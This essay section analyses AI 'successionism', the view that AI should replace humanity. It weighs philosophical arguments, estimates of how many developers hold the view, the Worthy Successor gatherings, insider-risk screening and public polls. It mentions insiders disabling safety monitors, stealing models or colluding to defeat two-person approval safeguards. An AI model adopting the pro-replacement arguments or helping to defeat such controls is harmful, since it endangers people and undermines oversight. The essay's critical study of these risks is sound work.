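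Under this split, someone can accept the whole wellbeing argument and still have almost nothing to gain from human extinction. Keeping humans sacrifices very little wellbeing and insures against the theory being wrong. But Torres reports an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. Reserving 0.01 per cent for humans would then mean giving up at least 10⁵⁴ of them, which anyone certain of total utilitarianism would think too many to give up for a few billion humans. The compromise will therefore appeal only to people who admit they could be mistaken or who need the cooperation of others.

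The bargain would also be hard to keep once digital minds outnumbered and outpaced humans. Digital minds would then win every vote. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. If the payments were equal, rapid copying would push each one below what a human needs to survive. Spending the money wherever it did the most good would mean giving a digital mind another year of life rather than giving a human another day.

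Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying digital minds, and point out that people would accept limits on human births if anyone could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They also suggest building most digital minds to want to protect humans, though they are unsure whether it is right to design someone's wishes in advance. Under either arrangement, humans would survive and prosper but would probably have lost control of their future.

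### Shiller's gentler version

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for human extinction without relying on total utilitarianism. Shiller assumes that people will one day be able to create minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness. He also assumes that leaving out human vices, such as cruelty and self-defeating desire, will be fairly easy. The second assumption depends on someone solving the alignment problem.

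Shiller then argues for the Future Beneficence Principle: if we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should, even if this changes who will exist. He argues from the case of climate change. Large policies affect who meets whom and when, and so which children are born. The people who inherit a hotter planet would not have existed under a different policy, so they can't say the chosen policy made them worse off. Yet most of us think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller concludes that what matters is how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. If that gives us a reason not to choose a worse-off population, he sees no good reason to deny that it also gives us a reason to choose a better-off one.

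A critic can agree with the climate case that any children who are born should inherit a decent planet, without agreeing that happier beings should be born in their place. Shiller anticipates that critics will distinguish harming from failing to help, and replies that this distinction is hard to apply when our choice determines who exists. The difficulty is real, but it may only show that the distinction needs a better formulation.

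The case for replacement is also weak on how it would affect people alive now. Shiller says replacement must be possible "in relative comfort", and expects the last humans to have their artificial progeny for company. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres discusses, thinks that much of what people value depends on others carrying it on, and that many would lose heart if they knew humanity was about to end. Artificial successors might continue the science and the music, but people would disagree about whether they could take the place of grandchildren, so the loss might be small for some and very great for others.

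Shiller's last premise is that resources are finite and artificial creatures would use them better. One objection is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He replies that it is probably easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that weren't designed for repair, and that even perfect humans would need food and land. Another objection is that human flaws give life depth. He answers that designers could include whatever flaws make a life better, even gambling problems. He tells people who value humanity as part of the world's variety that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. That last reply comes close to Shulman and Bostrom's split, and it weakens his thesis because the benefits of replacement no longer require extinction.

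Shiller rules out force and suicide. He proposes that artificial children gradually replace human ones, or that each human generation be much smaller than the last. He does not want to bar anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether failing to replace ourselves would be wrong. The plan therefore cannot reach its goal if people disagree. Even if 99 per cent of people chose artificial children, the remaining 1 per cent would be about 80 million people, enough to keep the species going. Ending the species would require overriding their choice, which Shiller forbids.

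### The argument from evolution

Richard Sutton's version of this argument begins with a four-step forecast. He told Patel that no authority or consensus governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He therefore calls succession inevitable.

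Patel agreed with all four steps, but the first establishes less than Sutton needs. If only a few companies and countries could build frontier systems, they could agree among themselves to stop or slow AI without a world government. Intelligence also does not reliably bring power within human societies, where the cleverest people seldom rule. A superintelligence might be different, but Sutton's forecast would then be a judgement about probabilities, not a certainty.

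The more serious gap in the argument is the step from what will happen to what should happen. In *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk, Sutton called AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said that, in that case, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But people don't embrace everything they consider inevitable. Doctors treat the sick even though everyone will die. People's approval can affect whether succession happens only if it is not certain, and then they need a reason other than inevitability to let it happen.

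Sutton does offer a reason for replacement. He asks Patel's listeners to take the point of view of the universe, which he divides into four great stages: dust, stars, planets with life and, now, designed entities. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, he says, while designed minds could understand and improve themselves. This explains why the change would be important, but not why it would be good. An asteroid impact can also begin a new stage, and that doesn't make it good. Other supporters of replacement have reason to be wary of taking evolution as a guide. Shiller blames evolution for many human miseries, because it selected traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy.

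Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, thinks humanity's poor record strengthens the temptation to "let the better intelligence win". Sutton told Patel that he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad" and is therefore open to change. Patel replied that someone unhappy with the tsar in early twentieth-century Russia would still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, and wants people to try to make the future good. That concession greatly weakens the idea that the more intelligent party deserves to win, because if winning were enough to justify replacement, it would justify a massacre as readily as a peaceful handover.

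### The argument from descent

Some argue that if AIs are our children, we should let them inherit the world, because parents expect their children to outlive them and decent parents do not resent it. John Danaher makes a careful academic case for part of this view in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that creating artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after we die.

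AIs may not be humanity's children at all. Sutton says that regarding them as offspring is a choice, and if he is right, people who decline to do so have not overlooked a duty to them. Patel replied that kinship would not settle the matter anyway, since the Nazis were human and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be alarmed at handing them power. He thought people should treat AI as they treat their children, by trying to give it good values before it becomes powerful.

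The comparison with parents is also an argument against replacement, because parents have duties to the people who already depend on them. A couple with two children may have a third, but may not give it the older children's food, even if it is likely to be cleverer and happier. Children alive today likewise have a stake in the future, and creating AI does not remove it. Human children inherit when their parents die, and they do not normally take over the homes of other people's children.

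Shiller uses a different idea about parenthood, the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents who can choose should select the child expected to have the best life. Shiller extends this to artificial children, and thinks it doesn't matter that they would be made of silicon. But a principle about which child a couple should have applies only to their own family. It does not determine how many children their neighbours may have, or who should own the planet.

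Consent is the greatest difficulty. A couple can agree to have a child, but the builders of a successor species would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom they had never asked. Sutton was right when he remarked that most people already have no influence over atom bombs or governments, but their lack of influence there doesn't mean they consent to being replaced. Later in the interview he said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. That condition would rule out any replacement that a substantial number of people refused.

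This argument doesn't justify killing anyone, since children aren't entitled to murder their parents for the inheritance. It doesn't require humans to die out either. Danaher's idea of a collective afterlife gives us a reason to create artificial offspring, but humans could live alongside them.

### Williams and the human side

Successionists often treat attachment to humanity as a bias that an impartial judge would set aside. Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, denied that we have any such judge to satisfy. He thought it muddled to ask whether humans are important to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. In his view, people who give humans special treatment need only mean that humans are "more important to us". If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are.

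Opponents call this preference for human beings speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replied that racists, once challenged, had to defend themselves with false claims about other people's intelligence or morals, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason by itself. He admitted that this does not prove the preference innocent, but he asked why self-awareness or rationality should count when being human does not. If opponents say that we value those traits, we value human beings too. If they say the traits are simply better, they are again appealing to the universe's point of view.

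Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Someone who rejects all loyalty to the species would have to wonder whether any reluctance to agree was just another self-serving prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" The successionist's case is very nearly the aliens' argument, with a superintelligence in their place.

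Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and reports replies to Williams from Peter Singer and Savulescu. Singer wrote, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could find our removal the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, but said we should accept removal if that were really so. Savulescu allowed that people might resist out of self-interest, which Grau considers a change of subject because it leaves the moral case for removal unanswered. Savulescu also wrote that we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". Both are established moral philosophers who followed their principles to an unwelcome conclusion, so it is hard to treat every form of the human-replacement view as a sign of malice or disturbance.

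Loyalty to one's own kind has an ugly history, as Williams acknowledged, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds might one day look like racial supremacy. It is also unclear who would count as our kind. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon. Grau thinks we would still regard them as human, because our everyday idea of a human being doesn't depend on genetic code. If he is right, AIs who lived among us long enough might eventually count too. Williams gives people who want humanity to continue a good answer to the charge that they are merely bigots. His argument does not show that people without that loyalty are mistaken, but it explains why the rest of us need not give way to them.

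### If AIs are not conscious

A system might speak, plan and invent better than any human without having any experiences. If so, the wellbeing argument fails for anyone who thinks wellbeing consists of experiences, because the system would have no wellbeing. Replacing people with such systems, however many there were, would end human wellbeing and create none in its place.

The argument survives in a weaker form if wellbeing means getting what one wants. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a system could have preferences, in the sense of goals that explain its behaviour, even if it is not conscious, and that some philosophers grant moral status to agents without consciousness. But it is hard to believe that satisfying an unfeeling machine's preference for fourteen stars could be worth a human life.

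Shiller concedes that his case depends on conscious machines, and calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had made any. He warns sceptics not to rest everything on this doubt, because a better understanding of the mind might remove it. He expects machine consciousness because he thinks artificial parts could do the work of neurons, and minds built from them would act as we do. Stewart argues that feeling requires a biological central nervous system, which nobody can manufacture or simulate, and that even a conscious AI without one would not be fit to lead. He mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that manufacture and simulation are impossible. Until someone settles the matter, irreversible replacement would be a very bad bet, since waiting keeps both options open.

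If the machines replacing humans were unconscious, the descent argument would be only a metaphor. People sometimes call their books or buildings their children, but they don't owe them an inheritance, and an unconscious machine probably wouldn't have one of Danaher's "human-like lives". The evolutionary argument would be unaffected, because it concerns intelligence and power, and an unconscious system could have both. Its supporters would then have to welcome even a universe with no conscious beings left.

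## How common the views are and whether they predict conduct

Nobody has a reliable count of how many AI developers accept human replacement. The best-known figures come from a single AI researcher, Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley, and range from 1 to 15 per cent.

### Critch's estimates

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch wrote that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and "maybe as high as 10%", feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on his own conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom, he said, had told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

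Hendrycks attributes two more specific estimates to Critch: that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they expect AIs to be morally better than people and to improve the universe, and that about 5 per cent accept it because AI will be fitter to survive and nearly all species eventually die out. Hendrycks does not explain how Critch arrived at either number. If the groups don't overlap, they total 15 per cent, above the top of the range Critch gave in 2024. Critch may have changed his mind, or "AI professionals" may be a different group from "AI developers".

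The range is this wide because Critch spoke to people he happened to know and had to judge for himself which remarks amounted to acceptance. Chance alone would produce a narrower range. If he had picked 300 developers at random and 15 had accepted extinction (both numbers are invented), the true share would very probably lie between 3 and 8 per cent.

Critch also counts people who don't hold the human-replacement view. He defines successionism as foreseeing that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting it, and he lists six attitudes that can lead to it. Some fit the view well, such as regarding AIs as humanity's children or thinking a transhumanist future is worth the sacrifice of humanity. Others are plain selfishness and short-sightedness, which he compares to the attitudes of tobacco and oil executives. A developer who only wants to get rich, whatever happens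 to everyone else, has no opinion about whether AI should replace humanity. Critch's definition also leaves out anyone who would welcome a handover to AI in a thousand years but not in this century.

Critch also has strong views of his own on the subject. He puts a 50 per cent chance on humanity gradually ceding the planet to machines and dying out as a result, because he thinks 1 to 10 per cent of people will tolerate it while they grow more powerful. He co-founded a healthcare company partly to keep the economy serving humans. This doesn't make his estimate wrong, but because he already thinks successionists are driving the world towards extinction, he may hear acceptance in a remark that someone else would take as gloom.

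Other insiders give impressions without numbers. Jasmine Sun told Qureshi about a man who worried less about what would happen to humans than about the possibility that "the monkeys [humans] are still running the show". Sun does not think this belief is common inside the AI companies. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that many AI researchers complain that people are too committed to the human species, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Both could be right. If 5 per cent of researchers held the view, a journalist who interviewed sixty of them would meet about three, and a critic with decades of contacts could meet enough to call them "many".

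### Surveys of likelihood

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about human extinction several times, but have mostly asked how likely it is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment above 10 per cent. Respondents who gave the same estimate may have been horrified by the prospect, resigned to it or pleased.

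Respondents to the same survey disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future. Because the question took humanity's future as the standard, a successionist who judges progress by what is best for the universe had no way to record that.

RAI UK, a British research programme on responsible AI, collected researchers' concerns in their own words. Its *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of nearly 4,000 respondents were preoccupied with everyday problems, not apocalypse. Malicious use of AI, for example, made up 10.6 per cent of the concerns. This is some evidence that few researchers spend their time worrying about extinction, but it doesn't show how many would accept it, because neither people who would welcome an AI takeover nor people who think it impossible have reason to list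 it as a concern.

No published survey seems to have asked AI developers directly whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Some developers would probably lie even if their answers were anonymous. Pollsters address this problem with a list experiment. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus the sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to agreeing with the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who do.

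That privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 2,778 respondents, the margin of error would typically be about plus or minus seven percentage points, so researchers could distinguish 15 per cent from zero but not 1 per cent from 5. An anonymous direct question would give a more precise estimate, but respondents would be more likely to lie, so it would be sensible to use both methods.

### The Worthy Successor meetings

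Daniel Faggella's two gatherings in 2025 are the best public evidence that people close to frontier AI are interested in replacement. Tangermann reports in *Perchance to Dream* that the June meeting took place in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Faggella said on LinkedIn that he had attracted founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, as well as "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across the full range of thinking.) Faggella was describing his own event, and he said how important the guests were without reporting their opinions.

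The September symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences is better documented, because Vox sent a reporter. The audience, which included staff from major AI companies and from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy, applauded Faggella loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed asking AI to work out how to merge with humans and then taking it "off the leash", and expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from one of the major AI companies said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving, because the AIs had been trained on human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

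That researcher's remark is direct evidence that at least one person at a major AI company accepts human extinction. It is not evidence of how many others do. Faggella chose the guests, and people go to such events to argue, to meet investors or out of curiosity. Those who stayed for drinks did not agree with one another, since some wanted to enhance humanity and others wanted to leave it behind. Even if thirty employees of the big companies had attended and every one had been a convinced successionist, they would have been 0.3 per cent of a combined workforce of 10,000. (Both numbers are invented.)

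Vox nonetheless concludes that this is "not a fringe view". It notes that Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", that the start-up investor Garry Tan put "e/acc" in his social media profile and backed Verdon's company, and that Sam Altman once posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". These are signs of sympathy with building AI quickly. Altman's post reads as a boast about speed and doesn't mention who should inherit the planet. Faggella seemed to think his position was rare. He told Brad Carson, who had come to defend AI as a tool, that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with Carson.

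### Silence and showmanship

Some people who accept replacement keep quiet about it. Vox could name only the symposium's keynote speakers because the guests knew their view was taboo. Hendrycks argues that companies know such opinions can damage their reputation, and mentions Michael Druggan, who said he lost his job at xAI over posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". Hendrycks suspects that people with these opinions hide them in public and possibly at work too.

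The people who speak most freely often have the least to lose. Richard Sutton has said of human extinction that if people were really "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". This goes further than what he told Patel about succession, because it conditionally accepts extinction. But as Futurism points out, Sutton is a revered scientist who doesn't run a big technology company or design its models. An engineer at such a company could hold the same opinion and have good reason not to tell a newspaper.

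Counts of successionists can also be too high. Shocking opinions attract followers, and Verdon built an audience for e/acc under the name Based Beff Jezos. Some posts about the end of humanity are jokes or attempts to annoy people who worry about AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imagined future in which talk of destroying humanity becomes popular and people pass it off as humour so that they can deny meaning it. Such ambiguity makes counting difficult, because taking every joke seriously will inflate the number of successionists and dismissing them all will miss some.

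Retelling also makes the views seem more common than they are. If a journalist interviews fifty researchers and one of them calls humans monkeys, readers will remember that one. A single remark can also be repeated in several articles and seem to come from several people.

Hendrycks adds another source of error by treating utilitarianism, a broader philosophy, as a sign that someone accepts human replacement. He thinks a large fraction of people in AI development are utilitarians or lean that way, citing the friendships, marriages and past jobs that connect AI company staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. But he concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction, so their connections can't be used to count people who accept it.

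The two biases probably affect different groups. Anonymous accounts and public provocateurs make the view look more common online than it is, while employees of AI companies make it look rarer among themselves than it is. Most of this evidence would fit either 1 per cent or a few per cent of developers holding the view, and none of it rules out 15 per cent.

### Why people near AI might come to believe it

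Working on AI could make people more likely to accept replacement, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, proposes an explanation of this kind in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Memetics is the study of how ideas spread, mutate and compete, much as genes do, whether or not they are true. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay is about why it might spread.

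His account starts with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the argument that humans would struggle to control minds much more powerful than their own. They work to bring those minds closer anyway, and almost all of them want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad that machines will surpass them at things they are proud of, dread the thought of extinction, and not want to be on the losing side of history. A few centuries of experience have also taught people that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI could end human life.

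People under this strain try out combinations of old ideas, then keep and repeat the ones that relieve it. The most comforting combination would let an AI developer believe that the work is heroic, that it fits the direction of history and that the future will be good. The human-replacement view supports all three beliefs. If AI is a worthy heir, human extinction is no longer a catastrophe, and the engineer who hastened it has done something admirable. The ideas behind this view are easy to find. Some people already think badly of humanity (Kulveit quotes Faggella's phrase "dumb apes forever"), and others compare a preference for humans to racism or describe AIs as our children.

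Kulveit doesn't think most developers end up accepting human replacement. He lists more popular ways to relieve the same discomfort, such as believing that it's better for the good guys to build AGI first, that safety researchers need to be close to the work, or that the risk isn't very high. He also suggests that chatbots now help spread milder versions of successionism. Users protect and promote chatbot characters that seem conscious, while companies train their models to appear harmless. He thinks that, as a result, people talk a lot about partnership and cosmic evolution but rarely talk openly about replacement.

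Two readers raised good objections to the essay. One thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write a very similar essay about people who fear AI, who also belong to a close community, feel intense dread and have a story in which they are the heroes. The other thought Kulveit had wrongly assumed that successionists feel as he does. This reader believed most of them had never felt fear or sadness about AI, because they had always taken for granted that progress is good.

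Researchers could test Kulveit's expectation that the pressure will be greatest for people who are closest to AGI, both in time and in their social circle. If he is right, the human-replacement view should be more common in teams that build frontier models than among otherwise similar programmers elsewhere, and it should spread as AGI approaches. Comparing the two groups wouldn't be enough, because people who already like the idea of machine successors may be drawn to frontier teams. Researchers would need to question the same people before they joined and again a few years later. If people adopted the view only after joining, that would support Kulveit's explanation.

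Another test would track people's distress about their work. If Kulveit is right, the new converts should mostly be people who had earlier reported being torn about their work, and their distress should fall once they convert. If the second reader is right, most successionists would never have been distressed. Hans Moravec does not fit Kulveit's account well, since he was calling robots our descendants in the 1980s, when they could barely cross a room. He is only one case, but his example suggests that people can reach the view when AGI is not near.

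### From attitudes to actions

If Kulveit is right, a belief in replacement may result from building AI rather than cause it. An engineer who adopted the belief to feel better about a job would have done the job anyway. Excluding that engineer while keeping a colleague who is sure the risk is low might make no difference to safety.

People's stated opinions can be a poor guide to what they do. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. They visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90 per cent of those that replied said they would not.

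Later research found a closer connection. Stephen Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a group had an attitude and half of the group later acted in the matching way, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that 69 per cent of those with the attitude acted, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, combined 128 experimental conditions with about 4,600 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.5.

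Both analyses found that some attitudes predict behaviour much better than others. The best predictors are confident, stable attitudes that come easily to mind, especially those formed through direct experience. A remark over cocktails that extinction would be okay "on the cosmic level" has few of these features. Nobody has experience of replacing humanity, and the remark doesn't commit the speaker to doing anything. If somebody has defended replacement in public for years and given up time or money for it, their attitude is a better predictor of what they will do.

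Even so, we can't apply these correlations directly to sabotage at an AI company. The studies mostly concern ordinary behaviour, such as choosing a product or taking part in an activity. Disabling a safety monitor or stealing a model is illegal or at least a sacking offence, and very few people would do it whatever they believed. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how people at AI companies behave depending on whether they hold the human-replacement view.

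### Screening in nuclear and pathogen work

Governments have more experience choosing people for work in which one insider could do enormous harm. The US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors and medical staff check them for drug and alcohol abuse, negligence, crime and signs of serious mental strain, both before and after they start work. Investigators also consider allegiance to the United States, the closest the process comes to a test of belief, but they judge it largely by what people have done and which groups they have joined.

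Researchers can't easily tell how well screening prevents insiders from sabotaging nuclear weapons. Such sabotage is so rare that a record without disasters could reflect good screening, good locks or a lack of people who want to try. Researchers also can't learn what the rejected applicants would have done if hired.

The United States considered extending this kind of screening to biology after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax, had sent them. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether everyone with access to the most dangerous pathogens should go through a national reliability programme.

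In its 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, the board advised against one. It found little evidence that such programmes can predict who will become a threat, and it worried that a new one would drive scientists out of useful research. The FBI was already checking these scientists for criminal records and other legal bars. The board preferred that laboratories strengthen their own practices by checking references properly and encouraging staff to report worrying behaviour. The government later went somewhat further. Since 2012, it has required laboratories holding the most dangerous agents to assess people's suitability before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards.

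An AI company could watch for similar warning signs, such as an employee copying model files without permission or lying about a safety test, which are much closer to the harm than an opinion about the distant future. The board's doubts about prediction should also weigh more heavily against a belief test, because the programmes it examined relied on facts that investigators can check, such as drug abuse and criminal records, and they have no comparable way to check what somebody thinks about the end of humanity.

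### An example with 1,000 staff

An example with invented numbers illustrates the possible benefits and drawbacks of a belief test. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 staff, and 150 of them hold the human-replacement view (15 per cent, the highest figure that Critch's estimates allow). Suppose also that 1 in 100 of the holders would do something seriously harmful because of their position, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the other staff.

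| | People | Chance of acting harmfully | Expected harmful actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the view | 150 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 |
| Don't hold it | 850 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.85 |
| All staff | 1,000 | | 2.35 |

If a company could identify and exclude everyone who holds the view, it would remove 1.5 of the 2.35 expected harmful actors, or about 64 per cent of the risk. It would also exclude 148 or 149 people who would have done no harm. If it filled the empty posts with people who don't hold the view, the replacements would add a little risk, and the reduction would be about 57 per cent.

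The result depends heavily on the assumption that people who hold these views are ten times as dangerous as others. If they were only twice as dangerous, excluding them would remove about 26 per cent of the risk. If they were no more dangerous than anyone else, excluding them would remove 15 per cent, the same as dismissing 150 people at random.

Lying could ruin the test. If 100 of the 150 holders hid their opinions, and they were as dangerous as the honest ones, the company would remove only about 21 per cent of the risk. The dangerous ones would probably be the most willing to lie. In the worst case, the company would exclude 50 harmless people for answering truthfully and keep all the dangerous ones. Staff would also have learned not to discuss the subject, so they would be less likely to notice a colleague who was moving from talk to planning.

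The example also shows why the correlations from psychology are hard to use here. Holders are ten times as likely as their colleagues to act harmfully, but the correlation between the view and harmful conduct is only about 0.07, because almost nobody in either group acts harmfully. Even if every harmful actor were a holder, the correlation would be only about 0.12. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that a belief is irrelevant to safety. But even when holders are ten times as likely to act harmfully, screening for the belief can wrongly flag 99 of every 100 people it identifies.

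The calculation assumes each employee acts alone. Critch thinks successionists with different motives could work together without comparing their reasons. If he is right, a small group of them could defeat a safeguard that requires two people to approve each step, and the danger would grow faster than the number of successionists.

### One chief executive

The trade-off is different when a board is choosing one chief executive instead of screening a whole workforce. Under the same invented odds, a candidate who holds the view has a 1 in 100 chance of acting harmfully, and a candidate who doesn't has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Rejecting the holder is still a mistake 99 times out of 100. But the mistake now denies one person a job, whereas about 149 people lost theirs in the previous example, and choosing the other candidate cuts the risk of harmful conduct by 90 per cent.

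A chief executive can also do more damage. Suppose companies' checks stop 19 out of 20 harmful acts by ordinary staff but only half of those by chief executives. Preventing one disaster would then require replacing about 2,200 ordinary employees who hold the view, or turning away about 220 candidates for chief executive who hold it.

Even that comparison probably understates the difference. An engineer who wants to act on a belief in replacement usually has to break a rule, while a chief executive may only have to make a decision the job allows, such as releasing a system early or spending less on safety. The executive in the opening example, who counted only part of the extinction risk as disaster, could do so without intending harm. If 1 in 10 such executives made a harmful decision, instead of 1 in 100, boards would have to reject only about 20 of them to prevent one disaster.

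Boards also know far more about a candidate for chief executive than a company knows about any one of 1,000 employees. They can read years of interviews, speak to former colleagues, and check whether the candidate kept earlier promises about safety. This helps them identify people who hold the view firmly enough to act on it. It also makes the view less useful for predicting conduct, because a long record of careful decisions is better evidence about one person than an average for everyone who shares an opinion.

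The board must also consider who would get the job instead. In the example, choosing someone who doesn't hold the view lowers the chance of harmful conduct by 0.9 percentage points. But if that person's carelessness adds one percentage point of risk, the choice makes the company slightly more dangerous.

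## How the public and the press see these developers

No published poll seems to have asked whether someone's views on human survival should keep them from directing AI, though writers on the subject often assume an answer. Torres puts both the world's population and the number of people who don't want digital successors to take over at about 8.3 billion, but cites no poll for the second figure. Vox says most people are "definitely not okay" with human extinction.

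Pollsters have often asked people about AI companies, occasionally about human extinction, and hardly ever about what they know about developers' beliefs. An answer on one of these subjects can't substitute for an answer on another. For example, someone may distrust AI companies because they fear losing their job, without having heard that anyone at those companies would accept human replacement.

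### Superintelligence and the companies building it

The most detailed survey on superintelligence is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted for Max Tegmark's campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Those who said "never" were 30 per cent of all respondents. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed "as quickly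 as possible".

The description may have encouraged caution. In it, the firm told respondents that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks", though it also mentioned "enormous benefits". The firm asked about several policies separately, and some people agreed with conflicting ones. Among respondents who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but a larger share supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. The poll is good evidence that most Americans want caution, but weaker evidence of which policy they want. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a majority of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026 preferred safety measures to either an outright ban or leaving the companies alone.

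Bryson Gillette also asked people to rate reasons for not developing superhuman AI. Sixty-six per cent called the "potential extinction of humanity" a good reason, and 23 per cent called it a bad one. The 23 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of successionist views, because every risk on the list, including the concentration of power and changes to human society and values, had between 22 and 24 per cent calling it a bad reason. Some of these people presumably thought the risks were unreal, and others may have been confused by a question about how good a reason is for not doing something.

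The same respondents were fairly open to changing humans. About 53 per cent thought that "expanding human capabilities and consciousness" was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 58 per cent said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. People can evidently fear that AI will wipe out humanity and still like some of what transhumanists promise.

In an April 2025 Pew Research Center study cited by the Future of Life Institute, 59 per cent of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen since the previous year, and that 47 per cent of adults under 30 now thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 per cent in 2025. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, technology companies came fourth overall, behind international scientific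 organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, but first among the respondents who knew least about AI.

None of these questions names a chief executive or mentions anyone's philosophy, and Americans have many other reasons for distrust. For example, in a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70 per cent thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of jobs.

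### What people know, and how much they mind

The closest thing to a poll on public awareness of these developers' views is now old. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found that 44 per cent of Americans had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build a superintelligence, and that 23 per cent thought trying was a good idea. More people probably know of the goal today, because the companies have talked about it a great deal since then. But anyone who hadn't heard of the goal in 2024 is unlikely to have heard what some of the companies' staff thought about the end of humanity.

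People don't always treat a danger they know about as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. The headline is unfair to the 25 per cent, who were asked for only two issues and may care a good deal about a third. Still, the figures imply that only about 2 per cent of voters both expect extinction and rank AI near the top, so most of the few who rank it highly don't seem to expect extinction.

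### Would people accept being replaced?

Pollsters have asked about transfers of power to machines that are much smaller than human replacement. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool was proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone, while 81 per cent wanted both the AI and a human. This suggests that the public may not step aside once machines are better, but a preference about medical scans is weak evidence of what people think about the future of the species.

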